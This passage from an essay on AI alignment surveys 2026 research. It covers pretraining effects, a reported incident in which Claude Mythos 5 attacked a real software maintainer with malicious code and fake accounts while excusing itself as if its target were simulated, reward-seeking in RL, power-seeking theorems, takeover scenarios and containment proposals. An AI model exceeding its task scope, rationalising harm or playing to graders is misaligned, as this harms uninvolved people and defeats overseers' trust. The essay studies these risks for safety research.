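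The researchers then gave each version thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but tempting. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The version trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding bad examples raised this to 51%, while adding good ones cut it to 9%.

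The invented documents had covered the same situations as these questions, so Tice and colleagues also used 1,503 questions without matching documents. On these, the good examples reduced misaligned answers from 40% to 6%. A difference remained after all four versions had gone through the same later stages of training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The good examples lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by at most four percentage points.

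This supports Law's claim that pretraining shapes behaviour, but not the hope that ordinary pretraining shapes it well. The 45% misalignment rate is only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing between two options. The version trained on little text about AI had a rate of 31%, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI increased misalignment. However, these were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right answer may still act differently when it has a long task and real tools.

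Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in later training (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026). Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. It also helped to train models on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's "constitution", which sets out how Claude should act and why. Training models directly on cases like those in the test improved their test scores but not their results in separate audits.

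In both experiments, people deliberately intervened to improve alignment. The results are evidence that developers can make real progress on alignment with methods they already have, but they don't show that alignment comes by default. If every developer adopted these methods, they would become part of ordinary training, which might then produce aligned systems by default. That result would still depend on the research behind the methods and on developers continuing to apply them.

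### The July incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. The models had access to the live internet, and some of their safety filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 with Claude Mythos 5, which would leave only one among the other models' runs.

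In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, but the maintainer was not involved in the test, and nobody had asked the model to attack anyone outside it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they made about four such additions and asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it carry on with the task, it continued the attack in every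 sample, even with 16 additions. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by saying that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would make it acceptable to continue. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably to finish the task. Anthropic found the same bias in its own incidents, along with recklessness in pursuing a task.

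These results are hard to reconcile with Garriga-Alonso's view that a model stops doing something once it knows it isn't supposed to. Law could fairly reply that humans make excuses too. But people wouldn't trust someone who could convince themselves that the people around them weren't real.

A single incident could be a fluke, so Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it didn't go through with an attack.

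| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
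| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros at the bottom have different explanations. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because it judged that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected an attack to fail. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might therefore attack.

The newer Claude models look much better than Mythos 5, and this may be real progress. But they also recognised far more often that they might be in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests. GPT-6 Astra, on the other hand, may be better aligned than it appears, because it stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might be more careful with real people.

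Cybersecurity challenges invite a model to think like an attacker, so it would also be wrong to judge all of its behaviour from them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed case.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 too strongly for finishing tasks, but they had little information about how Anthropic trained it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a July 2026 study by Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, provides more direct evidence. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or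 developers preferred another, then observed which preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more.

If the household assistant learned this lesson, it would tidy only the rooms that the inspector photographs. The run included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how a finished product behaves. But it suggests that the pressure Baum and colleagues described, to behave well only where somebody checks, can have a measurable effect.

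In December 2026, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij and colleagues, proposed a mathematical account of why traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task, such as seeking reward. Suppose developers have enough computing power for 10,000 rounds of training. If all the rounds use the same task, training has 10,000 chances to strengthen a trick that works only on that task. If the rounds are split evenly across 100 tasks, training has only 100 chances to strengthen each such trick, but it still has 10,000 chances to strengthen the habit of working out what the grader rewards.

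Varied training is the usual fix for bad generalisation. Moving the coin around during training stopped the video game agent from just running to the right. But pleasing the grader earns reward however the tasks vary, so variety alone can't discourage it.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in the same month that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that some kinds of training carry over and others don't. Järviniemi and colleagues think narrow generalisation may also explain why Mythos 5's actions didn't match its answers. Its training may have carried over well to direct questions but badly to long, difficult tasks.

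### From today's models to superintelligence

All this evidence is about existing models. To conclude that nobody needs to solve alignment, one also has to assume that the same will be true of much more capable models that have had much more reinforcement learning. Someone could accept everything that Law and Garriga-Alonso observe about current models and still reject this key premise.

Joe Carlsmith was fairly hopeful in a December 2025 talk about how human-like a safe AI has to be. He thinks that pretraining gives models human concepts that can become motives, whereas evolution couldn't make genetic fitness a goal for early humans because they had no concept of it. He also complains that some people treat every alignment failure as evidence but learn nothing from the successes. He argues that if capable models had alien goals, some should by now have reasoned that they want a very different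 world from ours and should therefore seize power, but he knew of no such case when he gave the talk.

Carlsmith nevertheless finds it plausible that AI systems will have somewhat alien motives, and argues that this needn't be catastrophic. An image classifier can mistake a subtly altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, which no person would do, and still work well on most new pictures. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that a system will be strange in the situations that matter and in a way that leads it to seize power. A system with slightly wrong values might be a terrible ruler of the universe, but so might a human, and developers are mostly trying to build assistants that follow instructions safely.

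Being human-like is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Carlsmith points out that a person in an AI's position would be in a very strange situation, and that we may want things from an AI, such as accepting retraining, that we wouldn't ask of a person. He says he is still scared. There will probably be a first time that an AI could succeed in taking over, and it will have to behave well then without having been tested under the same conditions. A scheming AI would also behave well in every test, which would make good test results unreliable evidence of safety.

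Steven Byrnes thinks the extrapolation fails altogether. In his February 2026 post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), he argues that an AI can achieve impressive things only by imitating people or by searching for actions that achieve its goals. He believes that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and that they aren't ruthless because the people they imitate mostly aren't. Search, he argues, makes a system ruthless unless somebody finds a way to prevent it, so a system that is taught not to lie learns to avoid getting caught lying instead.

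To argue that imitating people will stop being enough, Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position would invent new sciences and industries, as our ancestors did without outside help. To do the same, the models would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. Errors would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right. If they instead kept what worked, the influence of what they had learned from people would shrink over the centuries until the search for what works determined everything. Byrnes therefore expects a superintelligence to be ruthless by default, whether developers build it by modifying language models or by some other method.

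A commenter objected that people also search for what works, yet most aren't ruthless, because they have social instincts. A model that imitated people closely enough might copy both their inventiveness and their restraint. Byrnes answered that models can imitate what a person knows before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the process of learning something entirely new. Heise online reported that improvements in ability increasingly come from training after pretraining, which raises another difficulty for Byrnes. If he is right that such training makes models ruthless, we should already see them becoming more ruthless.

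The evidence on that is mixed. The results from o3 fit his prediction. In the simulated cybersecurity challenges, attempts rose from 0% to 7% to 32% across three successive GPT models. This rise also counts against Law, who expects alignment to deepen as models grow. But attempts fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, which we wouldn't expect if ruthlessness grew steadily with ability. Developers' choices make a large difference, although it isn't clear whether Anthropic fixed the problem or only stopped it from appearing in tests.

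The key premise is therefore unproven. Byrnes gives a reason it might fail but doesn't show that reinforcement must erase everything a model learned from people. Carlsmith gives reasons for hope without claiming that the problem is solved. The evidence so far should make us more optimistic about the next few generations of models than about a superintelligence that invents its own sciences.

### Tracking the default and protecting it

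Researchers can test whether ordinary training produces aligned systems before anyone has to rely on it. They could train models of several sizes, save copies after pretraining, after feedback training and at intervals during reinforcement learning, and give every copy the same tasks. Comparing the results could reveal trends that a single score for the finished model would hide, such as misbehaviour that falls with size but rises with reinforcement learning.

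The tasks should include long, frustrating ones with a forbidden shortcut available, because Mythos 5 behaved much worse than its answers to questions suggested. Researchers should also report how often each model recognised that it was being tested, and compare its behaviour in those runs with its behaviour in the others.

Researchers could test Byrnes's worry directly by extending the experiment by Tice and colleagues. They could give ten or a hundred times as much reinforcement learning to both the model that learned from good examples and the one that learned from ordinary text. A lasting gap between the two would be evidence that the influence of pretraining can survive that much further training. If the gap shrank steadily towards zero, the good behaviour of today's models would be weak evidence about how their successors will behave.

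If models' good behaviour depends on what they learn from human writing, developers should check whether each new stage of training damages it. They should also be careful about what they remove from the training text. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI ended up better behaved after later training than the ordinary model, possibly because it is easier to train away behaviour that a model has already learned to represent.

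As a further precaution, Carlsmith suggests not increasing a system's abilities and its permissions at the same time. Developers would leave a tested model unchanged while they extended its permissions. A family, for example, would use an assistant for some months before letting it pay the bills, and would not install an upgrade on the day it got access to the bank account.

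## Could the world be safe with AI that is not aligned?

A family might wait a few months before letting an AI assistant pay its bills, in case the assistant has the wrong goals. If precautions like this were enough to keep people safe, developers might not need to get the goals right. People who hope this is true argue either that misaligned systems would have no particular reason to seek power or that society could contain the ones that did. Other critics think that alignment wouldn't make the world safe and that working on it may even do harm.

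### Why almost any goal could favour staying on

The instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom stated in 2012, is that some things are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is the standard example. An assistant whose only goal is to lower the electricity bill can't do so after someone switches it off. Money, information and computing power also help with nearly any goal, and researchers often group all of these as "power".

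In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this idea into a theorem. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average across random goals. If every state of the world is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 0.5 on average, while an agent that can settle in the better of two gets 0.67.

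Now suppose that switching the assistant off leads to one lasting outcome, and leaving it on lets it choose among three others. If the rewards for the four outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The best outcome therefore requires staying on three times in four. If an assistant that stays on can choose among n outcomes,

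P(staying on is best) = n/(n + 1)

With 99 outcomes to choose from, the probability is 99%.

The theorem holds even if the rewards are not independent. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and staying on is best in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise their average reward in the long run. Under some technical conditions, if the lasting outcomes in one set include a copy of those in another, at least as many assignments favour the larger set as the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards make it best not to run straight into a ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result from perfect optimisers to many other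 ways of making decisions.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real goals aren't random, because developers try to choose good rewards. They also acknowledge that they conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

### From keeping options open to taking over

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has shown that many agents would pursue power just because it would help them achieve their goals, or that those that did would go so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A prediction of catastrophe depends on agents caring so little about such things that they would sacrifice humanity for power.

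The theorem doesn't supply this premise. It mostly concerns avoiding shutdown, and an agent that wants to save the whales has a reason to avoid shutdown too. Thorstad also doubts that counting outcomes predicts behaviour. If the assistant's "off" state were replaced with Dreamland, a closed network of 997 harmless states in which it counts different numbers of sheep, the same reasoning would put the best outcome in Dreamland 997 times in 1,000. People could then make dangerous agents harmless just by telling them about Dreamland. Anyone who replies that a sensible agent would regard all that sheep-counting as much the same has admitted that the number of outcomes isn't a good guide to what an agent will choose.

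We also learn little about an agent by reassigning its rewards. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he couldn't easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more reward assignments that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more likely to be one. As with the counting arguments about scheming, the result depends on how training selects goals, which the theorem doesn't model.

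Thorstad is less convincing about the informal case for catastrophe, which starts from the difficulty of giving AI the right goals. He is right that slight misalignment is nearly certain and usually harmless, as in a system that places a little too much value on people drinking green tea. He also thinks that language models understand too much to make the gross mistakes of simpler agents, such as one that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused. But such an answer is weak evidence of how a model will act, as the replays of Claude Mythos 5's attack showed. Thorstad's criticism shows that the argument for catastrophe is incomplete, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely.

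### When does power predict behaviour?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is right in the idea that AI agents would seek power by default. Suppose an agent can choose between two positions, and from the first it could bring about everything it could from the second, with the same probabilities, as well as other outcomes. Tarsney proves that an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the first. Survival usually fits this description, since an agent that survives can do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. If the first position improves the agent's prospects whatever its goal, as a large sum of money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to reach it.

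Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and then "more power" may not mean anything definite. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one of them, and the other three are then equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to a half, which leaves the others at a sixth each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest should choose A, because B leaves a one-in-six chance of the bad one. An agent that cares only about getting one outcome should choose B, which gives it a chance of one in two instead of one in three. We can't say which position an agent will prefer without knowing something about its goals.

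Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is the exception. No agent that maximises expected value would do better without it, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most informative about AI systems with a good chance of gaining such power, and much less informative about systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope to control everything and trying to is dangerous.

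Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. In a group of friends so deferential that any of them could choose everyone's pizza toppings, each has complete power over the order. Conflict is more likely between agents that want different things and refuse to give way.

Still, a tendency may be enough to cause trouble. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. Rare failures also add up. If developers independently train 1,000 systems, each with a 0.5% chance of trying to seize power, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one will try. Whether an attempt becomes a catastrophe depends on whether anyone can stop it.

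### Containing the systems that try

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) are fairly confident that people can keep the world safe even if AI is not aligned. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products and getting people to use them. Narayanan expects the transformative effects to take decades. In the future they consider typical, people and organisations stay in control, and controlling AI becomes a growing part of many jobs. They want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They also warn that drastic measures aimed at uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, as the critical response *AI is Not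 Normal Technology* notes.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. It might have ruled the world if it had been transported 200 years into the past, but today it is a pariah state that ranks 178th in income per person. Barak concludes that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence, and expects the world to stay stable if defenders have a large enough advantage in it over attackers. If they have four times as much, for example, they can cope as long as stopping an attack takes less than four times the computing power needed to mount it.

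Arvan, who believes that nobody can ever tell whether a model is aligned, wants society to treat AI much as it treats people, by encouraging good behaviour and by policing and deterring bad behaviour. People don't have to prove their good character before going out in public, because the police can usually deal with those who turn violent.

| Proposal | Assumption about power | Assumption about speed | What could undermine it |
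|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor: resilience | People and organisations remain stronger than AI systems | AI spreads slowly enough for institutions to adapt | A sudden jump in what AI can do |
| Barak: stronger defenders | Aligned systems outmatch misaligned ones | Defenders discover dangerous technologies first | A flaw that the defenders share |
| Arvan: policing and deterrence | The authorities can find and overpower an offender | They can act before the damage is irreversible | An AI that can copy itself faster than anyone can catch it |

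Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast concerns the median outcome, so it leaves room for much faster and more dangerous ones, which are worth guarding against even if the median outcome is safe. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the forecast itself, arguing that advanced AI won't spread slowly and that controlling AI without aligning it wouldn't be enough. Controls such as monitoring and restricted permissions can reduce the damage, but somebody has to keep them working as the systems improve.

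Barak acknowledges that speed is a problem for his argument too. Commercial aviation took 50 years to cut its rate of passenger deaths about a hundredfold, and he doesn't expect there to be nearly that much time with AI. His argument also depends on most of the powerful systems being aligned. If all the defenders were copies of one model, a single hidden flaw could turn them all into attackers. Barak concludes that the world can tolerate some misaligned systems, provided that developers align most of the others. He doesn't argue that developers can stop trying, and the first of his six thoughts is that AI safety won't solve itself.

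Policing has a similar limitation. It works for people partly because most of them, like Thorstad, wouldn't rob the bank anyway. No city has enough officers to restrain a population in which everyone would steal given the chance. Deterrence also requires an offender with something to lose. An AI with lasting goals might fear being shut down because it could no longer pursue them. But if it had already made a hundred copies of itself, the threat of shutting one down would be weak. And if its first crime left nobody able to punish it, the threat of punishment wouldn't deter it.

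### Knowledge that is dangerous in anyone's hands

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the debate about whether AI will escape control overlooks the main danger, which is the enormous power superintelligence would give to whoever used it. A deep understanding of nature can't be limited to harmless uses. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine and electronics but also to nuclear weapons. Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but others can undo the training. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful for creating pandemic agents.

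Nielsen worries in particular about a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill most or all of humanity. Barak disagrees. He expects very large attacks to be disproportionately hard to carry out, and he expects aligned superintelligences to discover new dangers in time to prepare. Nielsen answers that nothing in nature guarantees that a simple weapon has an equally simple defence. If such a recipe exists, even a large advantage in computing power might not help the defenders, because they would have to stop every attempt.

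Nobody knows of one yet. A possible candidate is mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, which some scientists believe could evade immune defences and spread unchecked. Many of the researchers who had been working towards mirror life have published a joint warning and publicly given up the work. So society can sometimes abandon a dangerous line of research, at least while it requires rare expertise. Nielsen fears that AI will make such expertise common.

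### Can alignment research do harm?

Nielsen also argues that alignment research has probably made matters worse. His main example is training on human feedback, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market. ChatGPT's success then helped start a race towards superintelligence. Nielsen desperately hopes he is wrong, but he believes that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely.

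For example, suppose society needs ten years to prepare for a dangerous new technology that AI will make available in twelve. If better-behaved AI products attract so much investment that the technology arrives in eight, society will face it two years before being ready, even if every company's models behave perfectly.

The size of the effect is very uncertain, though, because other advances also made chatbots attractive and somebody else might have started the race a little later. Nielsen's argument also doesn't apply equally to all alignment research. A technique that makes a product pleasant to use speeds up sales, while a test that exposes a hidden danger may delay them. The argument is a good reason to ask which effect a project is likely to have, but it gives little support for preferring systems that ignore their developers' intentions.

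### Aligned parts, misaligned whole

Some experimental evidence supports Großmann's claim that alignment doesn't carry over from individuals to groups. He cites a study in which Shen and colleagues (2026) built both single agents and organisations of several agents from models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but did worse when judged by the constitution's ethical principles, possibly because dividing a task also divides responsibility. For example, an agent told only to write an advertisement may never learn what another agent has discovered about the product.

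Großmann acknowledges that none of the experiments he cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The group's behaviour might therefore reveal flaws that each agent already had. His general point doesn't depend on this, because even faithful assistants can empty the shops of bottled water. They could also overwhelm institutions that rely on letters taking effort to write. If every family's assistant sends a careful, honest objection to every building plan that might affect the family, the planning office could receive more letters in a week than it can read in a year.

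Großmann also describes a study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues (2018). Police who go to a district more often observe more of its crime. A program that treats these observations as evidence that the district needs more police will send more officers, who will then observe still more crime. Even if the observations are accurate wherever the police go, the program will concentrate patrols far more than the real crime rates justify. Correcting this requires understanding the whole loop, which can't be done by examining each decision separately.

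Even if the group of assistants is aligned as well, the same problem arises when it deals with banks, courts and other groups. Nobody can test every combination in advance, so somebody has to keep watching what happens after release.

### Ruled by a benevolent machine

If all of this works, superintelligent machines could run the world for our benefit. *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche* (2026), a short essay by the programmer Fernando Borretti, objects that many people who build AI want this future and use the word "aligned" to avoid hard questions about it. He says they answer worries about human powerlessness by saying that an aligned AI would care about human agency, and worries about democracy when the state no longer needs anyone's labour by saying that aligned machines would let nothing bad happen. Borretti compares this to solving politics by finding the right dictator,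 who would choose the right successor, and so on for ever.

This complaint is fair when someone defines alignment as whatever turns out well, but it is much weaker when people state the target in advance. An assistant could follow its developers' intentions perfectly and still leave people with no say in how they live, in which case alignment would not have answered Borretti's questions. But he goes too far when he suspects that the concept of an aligned superintelligence is incoherent, because people can misuse a coherent idea. Not all supporters of alignment want to hand over power, either. Barak wants AI to follow rules that people write and can change, so that it won't decide on a benevolent dictatorship.

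There may be no fully satisfactory way for a superintelligence to obey us. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines people who serve ants. If these people may do only what ants can understand, they can't use a fungicide, and a fungus destroys the colonies. If they get satisfaction from killing anteaters, they breed anteaters to kill. If they try to work out what ants would want if ants understood as much as people do, they end up holding committee meetings on whether ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. The analogy suggests that willingness to follow our wishes isn't enough if our wishes don't cover the choices that matter. It is deliberately extreme, though, and a system only somewhat cleverer than us could explain most of its plans.

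### Solving, handling or avoiding the problem

These objections suggest that alignment is not enough to make the world safe, but none of them makes it unnecessary. Nielsen compares alignment to arm strength for a swimmer with weak arms who wants to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms will probably help, but a swimmer who trains nothing else will fail. He calls alignment a subsidiary goal and denies that he wants uncontrolled AI.

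Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, offers a useful way to compare the alternatives. For him, failure is a "loss of control", in which AI systems that seek power against their makers' and users' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. People can escape failure in three ways:

| Option | What people do | What safety then depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the problem | Build no superintelligent agents, and perhaps get similar benefits from weaker AI | Everyone continuing not to build them |
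| Handle the problem | Build them, but without being able to use their main abilities safely | Keeping them to limited tasks or strict confinement |
| Solve the problem | Build them and become able to get their main benefits safely | Their doing the work well without seizing power |

The world avoids the alignment problem as long as nobody builds a superintelligent agent. Carlsmith would prefer to get the benefits of superintelligence too, but thinks people should give them up if necessary. Even solving the problem, in his sense, doesn't require AI with perfect values. In an earlier version of his essay, he allows that people might solve it by controlling superintelligences that don't share their values at all.

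His definition doesn't address Borretti's worry, because it doesn't count voluntary transfers of power as losses of control. If people willingly handed their governments to machines, it wouldn't count that as a failure. Handing over so much would also make a later seizure of power easier, because the machines would already run the army and the police.

### Does anyone gain decisive power?

The case for safety without alignment therefore holds only if no AI system or group of systems gains decisive power over people. Without that power, misaligned systems can still cheat, steal and kill, but people can stop them and repair much of the damage. If some systems do gain it, people are safe only if those systems don't use it against them, which depends on whether the systems' goals are aligned.

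Several competing superintelligences might prevent any one of them from taking over, but this wouldn't necessarily protect people, just as a war between two empires over a village may not help the villagers. Carlsmith considers it plausible, though not certain, that only another superintelligence could reliably keep a superintelligence in check. If so, safety in a world with superintelligences would depend on the motives of at least some of them. A world with only weaker systems would have a better chance of keeping them all in check by other means.

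This also limits how much comfort we can take from Tarsney's analysis. He finds power-seeking hardest to predict in a world where nobody can hope for absolute power, which is also where resilience and policing work best. The two arguments for safety are therefore likely to fail together, because concentration of power makes policing ineffective and power more tempting.

### Keeping power spread out

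If safety depends on nobody gaining decisive power, governments need to know how close anyone is to having it. They could record which models run hospitals, banks, power stations and weapons, how many of them depend on the same model, and how long each could keep running without it. Barring any single model from running both a city's electricity and its emergency services would limit the damage from a flaw in one model, even if nobody could find the flaw.

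Researchers need experiments that show whether a group of AI agents fails because of the agents themselves or because of how they are organised. They could first test each agent alone on the decisions the group will face, giving it all the relevant facts. They could then let the agents work together and vary who talks to whom, who sees which facts and who has the final say. If the agents decide well alone but badly together, their makers should change the organisation before retraining the agents.

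Nielsen suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society. Faster vaccine production and better checks on orders for dangerous materials would help against a misaligned AI, a terrorist using an obedient AI, and an ordinary epidemic. Institutions can also prepare for well-meaning AI assistants. For example, a planning office could run a trial in which thousands of AI agents submit honest objections, to see whether its staff can still find the objection from a neighbour who would lose the only road to their house.

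## How should research be planned when nobody knows whether alignment is possible?

A trial in a planning office uses money and staff that could instead go to alignment research or to slowing AI down. The best split depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic said it wanted a portfolio of research that was useful in all three, but expected to make the most difference in the intermediate one.

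### Where effort makes a difference

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) describes a campaign for a bill that seems to have even odds of passing a city council. Lobbying the council members is worthwhile if they are undecided. It achieves much less if they will all follow a mayor who has already decided, even though the campaigners don't know which way.

Forethought's model assumes that a given effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whatever the odds were before. A small effort then raises the probability of success by about

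gain = α × p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability without the effort and α measures how much the effort can do. The gain is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 100%.

Suppose that doubling the world's spending on alignment research multiplies the odds of avoiding a catastrophe by 1.5. If alignment is easy, the extra research might raise the chance of avoiding one from 97% to 98%. If alignment is hard but achievable, the chance might rise from 50% to 60%. If alignment to the standard that safety requires is impossible, and people build the systems anyway, the chance might rise from 0.1% to 0.15%.

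Someone who thinks alignment is either easy or impossible, with even odds, would put the overall chance of avoiding a catastrophe at about 49%. That is almost the same as in the hard world, but they would expect research to add only half a percentage point instead of ten. A 50% chance of success is therefore a good reason to fund research only if research could change the result.

Forethought designed the model for a different question, whether humanity will achieve a very good future. It also warns that α varies enormously between problems. Alignment could be possible but so difficult that doubling the research would make little difference.

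### Splitting a budget

The same three worlds can be used to decide how to divide a budget between alignment research, work on resilience and governance, and efforts to slow or stop development. The table shows how many percentage points doubling the spending on each would add to the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The figures for research come from the calculation above. The others are invented, on the assumption that slowing down is useless if alignment is easy, gives researchers time if alignment is hard, and is the main protection if alignment is impossible.

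| World | Alignment research | Resilience and governance | Slowing or stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard but achievable | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Impossible | 0 | 3 | 10 |

Suppose also that every further doubling adds the same amount. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that this is often roughly what to expect from work on a problem of unknown difficulty. If we have no idea whether a problem will take ten years of work or a thousand, each doubling of the effort is about equally likely to be the one that solves it. (This can hold only over a limited range, because no probability can exceed 100%.)

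The best split then gives each use a share of the budget proportional to its expected gain, because an extra dollar then adds the same expected gain in every use. If alignment has a 20% chance of being easy, a 60% chance of being hard and a 20% chance of being impossible, the expected gain from doubling alignment research is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.2 points. The gains for resilience and slowing are 2.6 and 4.4, so alignment research should get 6.2/13.2, or 47%, of the budget.

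| Easy / hard / impossible | Alignment research | Resilience and governance | Slowing or stopping | Gain from doubling the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 47% | 24% | 29% | 7.6 points |
| 20% / 60% / 20% | 47% | 20% | 33% | 13.2 points |
| 10% / 30% / 60% | 24% | 21% | 55% | 13.1 points |

Alignment research gets the same share in the top two rows, although the top row is much more optimistic. The easy world hardly affects the split, because little that anyone does there matters. The split depends mainly on how likely the hard world is compared with the impossible one. Someone who becomes more confident that alignment is easy has a reason to spend less overall, but not to move much money between uses. Someone who thinks alignment is probably impossible should still give research almost a quarter of the budget, because research would help so much if they were wrong.

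The model leaves out some important facts. Governments can slow AI by law, which may require little money but a lot of political support. The three uses also affect one another, since extra time helps more if researchers use it well.

### Forgetting the brakes

Slowing down may be useful even if alignment is easy. Chris Olah of Anthropic has drawn a scale of how hard alignment might be, and one of the easier levels is as hard as building a steam engine. His colleague Evan Hubinger thinks developers can manage a challenge that hard. But the history of steam engines isn't entirely reassuring. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot's vehicle had no brakes, which pumps had never needed, and it allegedly crashed into a wall.

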